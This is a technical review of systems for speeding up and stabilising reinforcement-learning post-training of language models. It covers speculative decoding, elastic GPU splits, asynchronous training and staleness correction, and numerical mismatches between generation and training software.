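A GPU generating one long answer has plenty of spare arithmetic capacity. Speculative decoding uses it to finish the answer sooner. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass. Suppose an answer begins "Ice floats because it is" and the draft model guesses "less dense because". The policy accepts the first two words and replaces the third with "than", so one pass adds three words rather than one. The rule for accepting guesses keeps the probability of every answer the same as in ordinary decoding.

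If generation takes a share R of the step and each pass produces α tokens on average, the whole step can become at most

1 / (R/α + 1 − R)

times as fast. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tested this at Nvidia with an 8-billion-parameter model and RLVR on mathematics. Generation took 66 percent of the step and each pass produced 3.32 tokens, which gives a limit of 1.86. The measured speedup was 1.41, because drafting and checking take time too.

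When the draft model guessed seven tokens ahead instead of three, each pass produced 5.06 tokens, but the generation speedup fell from 1.77× to 1.21×. For a model that had already learned to reason at length, guessing seven tokens ahead made generation slower than ordinary decoding. The draft model also has to suit the task. One trained on general conversation gave a speedup of 1.51×, and updating it during the run raised this to 1.63×.

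RLHFSpec, which Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, checks fewer guesses while many answers are in progress, because the GPUs then have little spare capacity, and more once only a few answers remain unfinished. It also evens out the load by moving answers between copies of the policy. In one example, one copy was writing 24 answers and another was writing only one. Moving five answers from the first to the second raised their combined speed from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second.

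Wang and colleagues tested RLHFSpec with an 8-billion-parameter model on chat and school mathematics prompts. Ordinary speculative decoding raised generation throughput by 18 percent. Adapting the number of guesses raised the gain to 95 percent, and moving answers raised it to 132 percent. But the whole step was at most 1.5 times as fast as with verl.

The RLHFSpec paper describes its system as the first attempt to use speculative decoding in RLHF. A month earlier, several systems had applied the technique to reinforcement learning for reasoning models, including Seer and those in *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025), *Beat the long tail* (2025) and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025). In a later system, *BubbleSpec* (2026), GPUs that finish early start generating answers for the next batch. The updated policy then uses those answers as guesses, so the final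 text still follows the updated policy's probabilities.

### Changing the split during generation

The best number of GPUs for each copy of the model also changes as answers finish. Zhao and colleagues measured how long Llama 3.1 8B took to add one token to each answer in a batch. With one answer left, spreading each copy over eight GPUs instead of two cut the time from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds, because each GPU had less to read from memory. With 128 answers, the same change raised the time from 24.4 to 30.9 milliseconds, because the GPUs spent more time exchanging results.

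The PAT system appeared in May 2026. It starts with many small groups of GPUs and combines them into larger ones when it predicts that this will save more time than the switch takes. To switch, PAT moves the existing weights and caches instead of restarting the generation software. In one test this took 5.5 seconds, while a restart would have taken 59.

On eight H100s with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, PAT cut generation time from 134.3 to 87.9 seconds and total step time from 172.5 to 125.6 seconds. This would save about 104 GPU-hours over a thousand such steps. The baseline was verl with the best fixed split for each setting, so the test was fairer than most. However, the researchers timed only steps in which at least one answer reached the length limit, where PAT can save the most time. The experiments used GRPO on mathematics problems, so the results apply to RLHF only if RLHF answers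 vary as much in length.

### Renting GPUs only when needed

A developer can also release idle GPUs instead of finding work for them. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses serverless computing, in which a developer rents machines for short periods and pays only while using them. It puts prompts with similar expected answer lengths on the same GPUs, so that the GPUs handling short answers can finish and shut down early. It also changes the number of GPUs from step to step and processes each prompt once, even when the policy writes several answers to it. Repeated prompt processing had taken about 22 percent of GPU time in one test with four answers per prompt.

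On mathematics, science and coding questions, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, RLHFless was up to 1.35 times as fast as a verl-based version without these features and used up to 44.8 percent fewer GPU-seconds. Wei and colleagues used GPU-seconds as their measure of cost, but a developer would save money only if the provider charged by the second or another job could use the freed GPUs.

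### What the large multiples mean

The reported gains depend heavily on what each system is compared with.

| System | Baseline | Speed of a whole step relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| HybridFlow | NeMo-Aligner without a key-value cache | 12.5 times on average, up to 20.6 |
| HybridFlow | OpenRLHF, early 2024 version | 3.25 times on average |
| RLHFuse | DeepSpeed-Chat | 2.5–3.7 times |
| OpenRLHF | Tuned DeepSpeed-Chat | 1.8–2.5 times |
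| ReaL | Its own fixed plan | 1.54 times on average |
| RLHFSpec | verl | Up to 1.5 times |
| PAT | verl with the best fixed split | 1.05–1.37 times |
| RLHFuse | Itself without overlapping | 1.2–1.4 times |

The largest speedups are over systems that lacked a basic feature or that newer software has since replaced. Multiplying the speedups together would count the same improvements several times, because most new systems include a fast generation program and flexible splits. Speedups over a well-tuned recent baseline are mostly below 1.5 times, though a speedup of 1.4 times on the same GPUs still cuts GPU-hours by 29 percent.

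Even comparisons between the same two systems can disagree. Hu and colleagues measured OpenRLHF at about twice the speed of DeepSpeed-Chat, but in Sheng and colleagues' averages the two were within about 15 percent of each other. The tests used different cluster sizes and software versions. Hu and colleagues had also tuned DeepSpeed-Chat and fixed some of its bugs, which makes their result for OpenRLHF more convincing.

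HybridFlow's average speedup over its rivals was largest for models with 70 billion parameters, at 9.64 times, partly because moving the weights of a large policy takes so long. Developers working with 7 billion parameters have less to gain from faster resharding.

Measured speedups depend on the lengths of the answers. Sheng and colleagues tested with answers of equal length, which left out stragglers, one of the main problems that later systems address. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on eight older A40 GPUs, PAT's speedup grew from 1.05 to 1.27 as the length limit rose from 6,000 to 16,000 tokens. A developer who already uses a current version of verl or OpenRLHF for RLHF on short chat answers can expect a speedup nearer 1.05 from a method like PAT.

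## Running generation and training at the same time, 2024–2026

In synchronous training, an update cannot start until the whole batch of answers is finished. Better scheduling shortens the wait for long answers, and asynchronous training removes it.

In an asynchronous system, one group of GPUs writes answers continuously. Another group updates the policy whenever enough answers are ready, then sends back the new weights. The drawback is that the policy now learns from slightly old answers. The staleness of an answer is the number of weight updates between the policy that wrote it and the policy that learns from it. If version 5 wrote an explanation of why ice floats and the trainer uses it to update version 8, its staleness is 3. Developers usually set a limit, K:

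(version being trained) − (version that wrote the answer) ≤ K

A higher limit lets generation run further ahead of training, and a limit of 0 brings back synchronous training.

RLHF trained partly on stale answers from the start. InstructGPT's developers made eight updates on each batch, so the answers were seven updates old by the last one. PPO's probability ratios and clipping are meant to handle this staleness. In asynchronous training the answers can be older, and their staleness no longer returns to zero with each new batch.

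### What overlapping saves

Running the two stages at once does not reduce the amount of work. In the PPO step that Mei and colleagues timed on 16 GPUs, generation took 44 seconds and everything else took 71, for a total of 115 seconds when they ran one after the other. If six GPUs generated continuously while the other ten did the rest, and each stage's speed were proportional to its number of GPUs, a step would take 118 seconds. This is about the same as running them in sequence on all 16 GPUs, though far less than the 166 seconds of separate placement without overlap.

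All the answers in that test had the same length. Overlapping generation and training saves time when lengths vary, or when a cluster is so large that each GPU gets too few answers to work efficiently. It therefore helps less with short chat answers than with long reasoning, and developers have built most asynchronous systems for reasoning and tool use.

### From RLHF to 405 billion parameters

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied asynchronous training, long used for game-playing programs, to learning from human preferences. The policy generated new answers while training continued on earlier ones that a reward model had scored. This made training 25 percent faster for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Of the algorithms tested, online DPO, which trains on pairs of answers generated during training, was the most robust to old data.

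In *AReaL*, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models asynchronously on mathematics and coding problems whose answers could be checked automatically. Their system limits how far generation can run ahead of training and puts the oldest finished answers into the next batch first. They reported up to 2.77 times the speed of synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, with equal or better final results.

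*LlamaRL* (2025) describes how Meta extended the approach to models with 405 billion parameters, using rule-based rewards. At that size, sending new weights to the generation GPUs was a bottleneck. *LlamaRL* estimates that OpenRLHF's method would take more than 15 minutes, while Meta's system copies the weights directly between GPU memories in about two seconds. The reported speedup of up to 10.7 times is over a system like DeepSpeed-Chat, so it also includes gains from lower-precision generation and from giving generation its own GPUs.

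LlamaRL corrects for staleness with importance weights. It multiplies the effect of each piece of text on the update by the same probability ratio that PPO uses.

Text that has become twice as likely under the current policy gets twice the weight. This correction is right on average but can be very noisy. If the current policy makes every token of a 500-token answer 1 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes 145 times as likely and can outweigh the rest of the batch. Developers therefore cap the weights, apply them token by token, or both.

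### New weights in the middle of an answer

PipelineRL (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy's weights while the policy is still generating answers. At each update, the generation software pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues from the next token. Version 5 of the policy might begin an answer with "Ice floats because" and version 6 might finish it with "it is less dense than water".

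The first tokens of a long answer are the stalest. Their maximum lag, in updates, is the time needed to generate the longest answer divided by the time per update, rounded up. If the answer takes 300 seconds and an update takes 20, its first tokens are 15 updates old when the answer is finished. Adding training GPUs makes the data staler because each update takes less time.

Piché and colleagues tested PipelineRL by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 128 H100s, using 48 for generation and 80 for training. A synchronous run uses so many GPUs poorly because a batch of 1,024 answers gives each one only eight to generate. An H100 running this model generates text faster almost in proportion to the number of answers in progress, up to about 128. The usual workaround is to generate many batches together and then make one update on each. This worked with 32 batches,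 but training diverged with 64. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as the 32-batch version, though the researchers estimated that version's speed from tests on fewer GPUs.

PipelineRL's oldest tokens lagged by more updates than any in the synchronous runs, but the version gap exaggerates how far the policy had moved. Piché and colleagues also measured the effective sample size, which for N answers with importance weights w is

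(sum of w)² / (N × sum of w²)

Fresh answers all have a weight of 1, which gives an effective sample size of 1. Four answers with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.57, so they are worth about 2.3 fresh ones. By this measure, PipelineRL's data were about as fresh as those from a synchronous run with eight batches at a time.

In-flight weight updates soon became common. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report from the company Prime Intellect, calls them critical for training on long rollouts. The company's system discards any rollout that spans too many versions of the policy.

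### Distant and cheaper machines

Generation GPUs do not have to be near the trainer if they can work with old weights for a while. Lambert notes that longer gaps between weight transfers make it easier to spread a run over several data centres. Prime Intellect generated the rollouts for its reasoning model *INTELLECT-2* (2025) on machines around the world.

The two groups of machines can also use different chips. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) list an hourly cost of $2.00 for an H800, which reads 3,350 GB per second from memory, and $0.22 for a BI-V150, which reads 800 GB per second. The cheaper chip therefore reads 2.2 times as much per dollar, and memory speed is what usually limits generation. However, the cheaper chip slows down sharply as answers get longer. The researchers' system, CadenceRL,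 keeps large batches of short answers on the cheaper chips and moves long ones to the faster chips. It generated up to 48 percent more tokens per second than the best alternative they tested.

### Several versions at once

Generating one answer with two versions of the policy complicates the training calculation. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running several versions at the same time on different GPUs. New prompts go to the latest version, while older versions finish the answers they started. At most K versions are active, and the system retires the oldest only after all its answers have gone to the trainer.

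As an old version of the model finishes its answers, DORA moves the remaining ones onto fewer GPUs and gives the freed GPUs to the latest version. An answer can keep its key-value cache when it moves, because the weights that produced the cache have not changed. Without this reallocation, generation for a model with 560 billion parameters took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous training.

With a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 H800s, DORA, built by the Chinese company Meituan, processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as the company's own synchronous system. It sped up generation alone by as much as 8.2 times, but the rest of the step still took time. With K set to 3, the reward stayed close to that of synchronous training over 100 steps. Meituan also used DORA on 4,096 accelerators, where generation was 3.6 times as fast for mathematics and up to 6.2 times as fast for agents. The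 gains are so large because these runs involve reasoning and tool use, which produce long answers.

### Matching generation to training

In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis describe an asynchronous system as a queue. Generation adds rollouts and training removes them. The trainer runs out of work if generation is too slow, and finished rollouts pile up and go stale if it is too fast. Chen and colleagues measured both speeds while training large models as coding agents, with rewards from automatic tests. The first two runs below had a staleness limit of 16.

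In one run, 192 GPUs generated rollouts for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters while 64 H200s trained it. The trainer could process 2.75 rollouts per second but received 1.95, so it should have been idle 29 percent of the time. Its measured idle time was 30 percent, and the training GPUs reached only 10.5 percent of their peak arithmetic speed.

The trainer had only a quarter of the GPUs, so its idle time wasted about 7.5 percent of the cluster's GPU time. If each stage's speed rose in proportion to its GPUs, moving 15 GPUs from training to generation would balance the two stages but raise output only from 1.95 to 2.10 rollouts per second. Making generation more efficient would save more GPU time.

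A second run, with the model GLM-5, split 256 GPUs equally between generation and training. The training GPUs waited 74 percent of the time, which is 37 percent of the cluster's total GPU time. One reason was that many problems were too easy. On 55 percent of them, all 16 rollouts succeeded, which gave GRPO no training signal, so the software dropped those groups. If they had been useful, the trainer would have received 2.2 times as many rollouts and been busy about 58 percent of the time instead of 26. Easy problems therefore explain much of the wait, but the model also increased its tool calls from 20 to 51 per rollout during training, which slowed generation.

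Starting more rollouts at once can create new delays. Each coding agent needs a sandbox, an isolated environment for running its code. When Chen and colleagues tried 960 rollouts at a time in another run, some sandboxes took an hour to start because the team had exceeded its account limit with the supplier.

### What happens to unfinished answers

When a batch is full, some answers are still incomplete. Developers deal with them in several ways.

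| Method | Unfinished answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | Training waits for them | Idle GPUs |
| Oversampling | The system discards them | Wasted work and a bias towards short answers |
| Partial rollouts | The system pauses them and resumes them later | Repeated processing and a mix of policy versions |
| In-flight updates | They continue under the new weights | A mix of policy versions |
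| DORA | They finish under the old weights | Several versions to run and coordinate |

Oversampling means starting more rollouts than the batch needs and using the first to finish. In the Qwen run, Chen and colleagues discarded 60 percent of the rollouts they started. The amount of GPU time wasted depends on how far each discarded rollout had got. Oversampling also leaves fewer long answers in the training data, and in reasoning tasks these often come from the hardest problems. Within a GRPO group, the remaining answers no longer represent what the policy would normally generate, so the group's average reward is wrong.

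Partial rollouts keep unfinished work but can make the GPUs repeat some of it. Slime, an open-source system that Chen and colleagues tested, deletes the cache of a paused rollout, so the model has to reprocess all the earlier text before continuing. For agents, the sandbox also has to stay open during the pause. The new policy may then have to continue from half-finished edits that it would not have made, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to a low success rate in their run. Chat answers are simpler to resume because they involve no sandbox.

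The speed of partial rollouts depends on the software. DORA was 1.11 times as fast as the Meituan team's own version of partial rollouts on 128 GPUs, but 1.76 times as fast as slime's.

### When staleness does harm

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *OPPO* that the drawbacks of using stale data in PPO-based RLHF outweigh the benefits. In their test, a staleness of 5 made the reward rise more slowly per step and produced a worse final model.

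OPPO overlaps generation with scoring inside each step. The policy sends its answer to the reward model in chunks, usually of a few hundred tokens, and the reward model processes each chunk while the policy generates the next. This overlap does not change the score, because the reward model computes it only after processing the whole answer. OPPO also starts slightly more answers than it needs and carries the unfinished ones over to the next step, starting fewer extra answers as the reward levels off.

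With a learned reward model and questions from Stack Exchange, OPPO trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to the same reward in 2,300 minutes, compared with 4,300 for PPO in the open library TRL. Across all tasks, the speedup was 1.8 to 2.8 times. Sending text in chunks made the 7-billion run 1.2 times as fast when used alone, and carrying answers over made it 1.6 times as fast. Carrying answers over makes some of them stale. About 20 percent of OPPO's answers waited one step, and 1 percent waited two or three. OPPO therefore supports keeping staleness low in RLHF, but it doesn't show that training needs perfectly fresh answers.

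*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a stricter compromise, in which the trainer processes finished answers while generation continues, but every answer in an update still comes from the current policy.

Other researchers have found much longer delays tolerable. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report stable training on answers 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method for training on old data matched or beat GRPO in mathematics and coding. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) tested another such method on preference training, among other tasks.

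These results can be reconciled with OPPO's because most of the methods that tolerate long delays correct the update for them, and the correction makes a large difference. He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on answers exactly 128 updates old. Ordinary GRPO reached 35 percent on MATH500, a mathematics test, while their corrected version reached 59 percent. Without the delay, the two scored about the same.

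The same number of updates can also change the policy by different amounts in different runs. Each update moves the policy less when the learning rate is small or the batch is large, so answers from five updates ago may be nearly current in one run and badly outdated in another. PPO's critic may add to the problem in RLHF, because it learns to predict rewards for answers from an older policy.

Whether asynchronous training looks better also depends on whether progress is measured per update or per hour. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that higher staleness limits slowed early learning per update, most clearly at a limit of 8. This happened even with automatically checked mathematics, so the harm is not specific to human feedback. But in their timing test on six GPUs, a synchronous update took 97 seconds and an asynchronous one took 26. Asynchronous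 training could therefore need 3.7 times as many updates and still finish at the same time, provided it eventually reached the same quality.

For RLHF with short answers, limiting staleness to one or two updates is safer. This removes much of the waiting, and a higher limit would save little more. Long reasoning or agent rollouts can justify more staleness if the developer also corrects for it.

### Filtering and reweighting old answers

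Li and colleagues' method, PACE, discards some stale answers before training. It separates the staleness that builds up while the policy generates an answer from the staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits to be used. Suppose version 10 of the policy generated the first half of an answer's tokens, version 12 generated the rest, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. Its average staleness is 4 versions, of which 1 came from generation and 3 from waiting.

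Waiting time is easier to reduce than writing time. If 400 finished answers are in the queue and the target is 300, PACE aims to reject a quarter of them. It counts waiting time in full but gives less weight to writing time, since a long answer to a hard problem is bound to span several versions of the policy. To decide how much writing time should count, PACE uses the updated policy to recompute the probabilities for the start of the answer. If they have barely changed, it largely ignores the version gap from writing.

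The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests at each method's best evaluation within 300 updates.

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 4 billion, with code tools | Seconds per update in the timing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% | 97.0 |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.3% | 29.2% | 26.2 |
| PACE, counting all staleness equally | 39.2% | 45.8% | 26.5 |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% | 28.2 |

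Filtering recovered the accuracy that asynchronous training had lost and added only two seconds per update. PACE matched synchronous training on the 8-billion-parameter model with 47 percent less GPU time.

He et al. keep the old answers but limit their influence. Suppose four answers to a prompt have importance weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 5.6, which average 2.0. With a cap of 1.25 on the average, their method multiplies all four weights by 0.625, which preserves the answers' relative influence. An earlier method, TIC-GRPO, would drop the fourth answer because its own weight exceeds the cap. When trained on answers 128 updates old, a model using the new method scored 59 percent on MATH500, compared with 55 percent using TIC-GRPO.

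Under certain assumptions, the method is guaranteed to converge despite the delay, meaning that the average squared gradient shrinks towards zero as the number of updates grows. With a fixed learning rate, one term in the bound on this average grows with the fourth power of the delay, so doubling every delay multiplies that term by 16. The guarantee does not cover systems that discard late rollouts, because the remaining answers would be unusually short. A developer who combined the cap with INTELLECT-3's staleness limit therefore could not rely on the guarantee.

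Training on recent answers more than once reduces the amount of generation needed. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) mix new answers with selected ones that the trainer has already used, so training can continue when generation falls behind. They report up to 2.06 times the throughput of other systems, with similar or better models, on reasoning and agent tasks. The selection matters, because when they simply reused a fixed share of the previous step's answers, learning slowed and the final model was worse.

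## Errors from using separate generation and training software, 2025–2026

Even an answer with a staleness of 0 can come from a slightly different policy, because most systems use one program to generate text and another to train. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same weights for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into vLLM, for generation, and FSDP, for training. The two programs gave the same tokens noticeably different probabilities. For some tokens, vLLM computed a probability of 1 where FSDP computed 0.

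Because of this training–inference mismatch, even a synchronous run that uses only new answers doesn't train on data sampled exactly from its own policy. Yao and colleagues first suspected that the mismatch arose because vLLM did not return the exact probabilities it had sampled from, so they patched it to do so. Some developers instead recompute the probabilities with the training software. This makes PPO's ratio start at exactly 1, but it only hides the mismatch because the tokens still came from vLLM's distribution.

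### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, give an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. The next number after 2 in this format is 2.015625. Adding half the difference, 0.0078125, to 2 gives 2 after rounding, and adding it again still gives 2. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.015625, and adding that to 2 gives 2.015625.

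A language model adds thousands of numbers in every layer. Kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, split these sums into parts, and the best split depends on the batch size, the length of the text and the number of GPUs. Generation software processes text one token at a time and training software processes whole texts, so the two usually split their sums differently.

In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive the probabilities are in a model with 30 billion parameters. Changing a single setting, such as the batch size, within one program shifted the probabilities by 95 to 99 percent as much as switching from the generation program to the training program. The researchers then made two runs agree exactly and changed one number in the first layer's input by the smallest possible amount. This moved the probabilities of later tokens by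 69 to 91 percent of the full mismatch, so removing most of the causes removes little of the mismatch.

Low-precision generation widens the gap. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data a GPU reads for each token, but rounds more coarsely. In mixture-of-experts models, rounding errors can also change which parts of the model process a token. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change the router's choice. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that combining 8-bit generation with bfloat16 training causes a larger mismatch in larger mixture-of-experts models.

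### How errors add up over an answer

In principle, the importance weights used for stale answers can also correct the mismatch exactly. Each token's ratio is then its probability under the training program divided by its probability under the generation program, and the logarithm of an answer's weight is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If the log-ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.01, an error of about 1 percent, their sum over T tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √T.

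The next table shows how this affects answers of different lengths. The last column is the effective sample size, which is e^(−0.0001 × T) for normally distributed errors.

| Tokens in the answer | Standard deviation of the log-weight | Change in the weight from an error of one standard deviation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 1.07 times | 99.5% |
| 500 | 0.22 | 1.25 times | 95% |
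| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.7 times | 37% |
| 50,000 | 2.2 | 9.4 times | 0.7% |

Li and Liu show that the variance of the exact correction can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For answers of 10,000 tokens, the correction makes a batch about as useful as one a third of its size, and at 50,000 tokens it makes the batch almost useless.

In practice, the errors are not independent. The generation program more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the training program does, so errors on the chosen tokens lean in one direction. Zhu and colleagues found that this one-sided part was only 7 to 10 percent of the average error during normal training, but unlike the rest, it does not cancel out. Over long answers, the typical total error was three times as large as when both programs only read existing text.

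For tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, the median error was 65 to 96 percent of the median change from one weight update. When PPO's ratio compares the two programs' probabilities, much of the apparent change in the policy can therefore come from differences between the programs.

### Runs that collapsed

In September 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance described four failed runs in which they used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools over several turns, with 1,024 rollouts per step. Training was stable at first, then the gradients exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes did not help. Some runs failed even though they made only one update per batch, which led the researchers to suspect the software rather than the algorithm. They have since revised their post to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

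Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they removed the mismatch and kept the rest of the training setup the same. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. With ordinary software, the model improved until about step 220. By step 300, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had fallen from 34.3 to 2.2 percent, and the share of correct answers in training had fallen from about 70 to 11 percent. With UniMatch, their system for making the generation and training programs match exactly, the model kept improving and reached 36.7 percent.

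The loss in these runs contained no probability ratio, so a mismatch between the generation and training software can do damage even when the algorithm never compares the two. Runs with and without the mismatch looked almost the same for the first 120 steps. The mismatch began to rise 12 to 28 steps before the gradients and the reward changed, which makes it a useful warning sign. At the onset of collapse, the one-sided part of the mismatch had grown to about half of the average error.

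Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once. However, they note that tests with VeXact, the exact-agreement system from *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), also showed that ordinary generation software destabilised training on this model and recipe.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that unstable training partly causes the mismatch, because the mismatch grows with the noise in the gradients. It proposes lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer. The two explanations are compatible because a small numerical error can start the problem and noisy updates can make it larger.

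### Weighting or dropping answers

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which corrects the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability, up to a cap. With a cap of 2, a token with a probability of 0.30 in training and 0.25 in generation gets a weight of 1.2. If its generation probability were 0.05, the ratio would be 6, so the weight would be capped at 2. verl, OpenRLHF and slime added TIS within weeks. Masked importance sampling drops tokens or whole answers with extreme ratios instead of capping the ratios.

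Zhu and colleagues' run with TIS still collapsed, 20 steps later than the uncorrected one, and finished at 4.0 percent on AIME. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one weakness of correcting token by token. Each ratio corrects the probability of the next token given the text so far, but does not account for how likely the policy was to write that text.

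Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios. In the 10,000-token example, the logarithm of this mean has a standard deviation of 0.0001, so random errors almost disappear. But an answer that is 2.7 times as likely under the training program as under the generation program gets a ratio of 1.0001, so GSPO stabilises the weights without correcting the difference in probability. It was also designed mainly to handle changes in the policy between updates.

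Developers can also use a geometric mean to decide which answers to drop. Liu and colleagues proposed this and report that DeepSeek adopted it for V3.2. The documentation for Swift, an open training library, describes a narrower filter that drops an answer only if its mismatch exceeds a threshold and its advantage is negative.

### Score centring

Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to small errors, even though SFT can learn from text written by an entirely different model. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) attributes this sensitivity to "drift", in which the mismatch between the generation and training programs pulls the policy towards the generation program's version of it, whatever the rewards are.

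Suppose an answer begins "Ice floats because it is", and the next word can only be "less" or "lighter". The training program gives "less" a probability of 0.70 and the generation program gives it 0.72. Every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. When "less" comes up, the update raises the model's raw score for that word by 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and when "lighter" comes up, it lowers the score by 0.70 (both times the learning rate). The average is

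0.72 × 0.30 − 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.02

It would be 0 if the probabilities matched, so the update makes "less" more likely for no reason. The generation program then receives the new weights and adds its own error again, and the next update pushes further in the same direction. In SFT, the source of the text does not change with the model, so the error cannot compound in this way.

Score centring subtracts the average push. For a token y with reward or advantage R, the loss is

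loss = −R × (log p(y) − Σ q(v) log p(v))

where p is the training program's probability, q is the generation program's, and the sum covers every possible next token v. Training treats q as a constant. In the example, the two pushes become 0.28 and −0.72, and their average is 0.72 × 0.28 − 0.28 × 0.72 = 0. Unlike an importance weight, the correction does not depend on which token the program happened to pick, so a rare token cannot make it explode.

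GRPO subtracts the group average, which does not remove drift. Advantages average zero over all the answers to a prompt, but not over the answers that share a beginning. If most answers that begin "Ice floats because it is" score well, their average advantage is positive and the drift remains.

Calculating the sum exactly would require the generation program to save a probability for each of about 152,000 possible tokens at every position, which takes about 20 TB for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each. Marek and Ryabinin saved probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position, which takes about 17 GB, and estimated the rest from the training program's probabilities. This worked as well as the full calculation and changed the running time by less than 1 percent.

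Score centring was tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with generation at progressively lower precision. With 8-bit generation, even the uncorrected run was stable for 800 steps and reached 58 percent training accuracy. When the key-value cache was stored in 4-bit floating point, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52 percent and TIS reached 51 percent. At the lowest precision, with 8-bit integers and a 4-bit integer cache, score centring reached 30 percent, TIS reached 12 percent, and every other method reached less than 5 percent.

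The last result overstates the errors a careful developer would face. In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the setup and found that this cache format had cut the starting model's accuracy from 37 to 4 percent because it omitted standard techniques for limiting the loss of accuracy. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately chose severe errors because mild ones would have taken too many steps to show differences between the methods.

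Aghajohari and colleagues also proved that full score centring is equivalent to using the generation program's raw token scores in place of the training program's own when calculating the update. Their method, Sampler Replay, copies the results of intermediate layers as well, and can give less weight to tokens on which the two programs differ most. On Sokoban puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 55.9 percent with Sampler Replay and 45.6 percent with score centring. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods reached the same level, but score centring reached it sooner.

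Evidence on combining score centring with TIS is mixed. Marek and Ryabinin recommend using both for stale answers, where the combination did better than either method alone. In most of Aghajohari and colleagues' low-precision tests, adding TIS slowed learning, and the 30-billion-parameter run did not improve at all. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that centring helps with capped weights for individual tokens but adds nothing to whole-answer weights if the developer already subtracts the group average.

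In a December 2026 lecture, Lambert covers score centring as part of current practice and says that both StableReinforce, from the training service Tinker, and the model Ripple-65B have adopted it.

### Reducing the mismatch

In routing replay, the generation program records which experts each token used, and the training program then uses the same ones (Wang, 2026). Zhu and colleagues combined routing replay with TIS, masking and score centring. When training restarted from step 200 of the failing run, the combination prevented the collapse and the model reached 35.8 percent on AIME, although 27 to 56 percent of the mismatch remained. Much of the remaining mismatch came from the training program, which gave different probabilities when it repeated the same calculation.

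Another option is to change the number format. Both bfloat16 and the older FP16 use 16 bits, but FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of 8, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large. But FP16 covers a much smaller range of values, so developers have to rescale the loss to stop small gradients from becoming zero. Marek and Ryabinin write that switching both programs to FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. LMSYS instead used 8-bit numbers in both programs, and reports that this removed the inconsistency caused by low-precision generation and made training faster.

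### The price of exact agreement

To remove the mismatch completely, the generation and training programs must produce bit-for-bit identical results. The usual starting point is batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* popularised in September 2025. These kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of how many answers are in the batch, so they cannot switch to a faster order when the batch changes.

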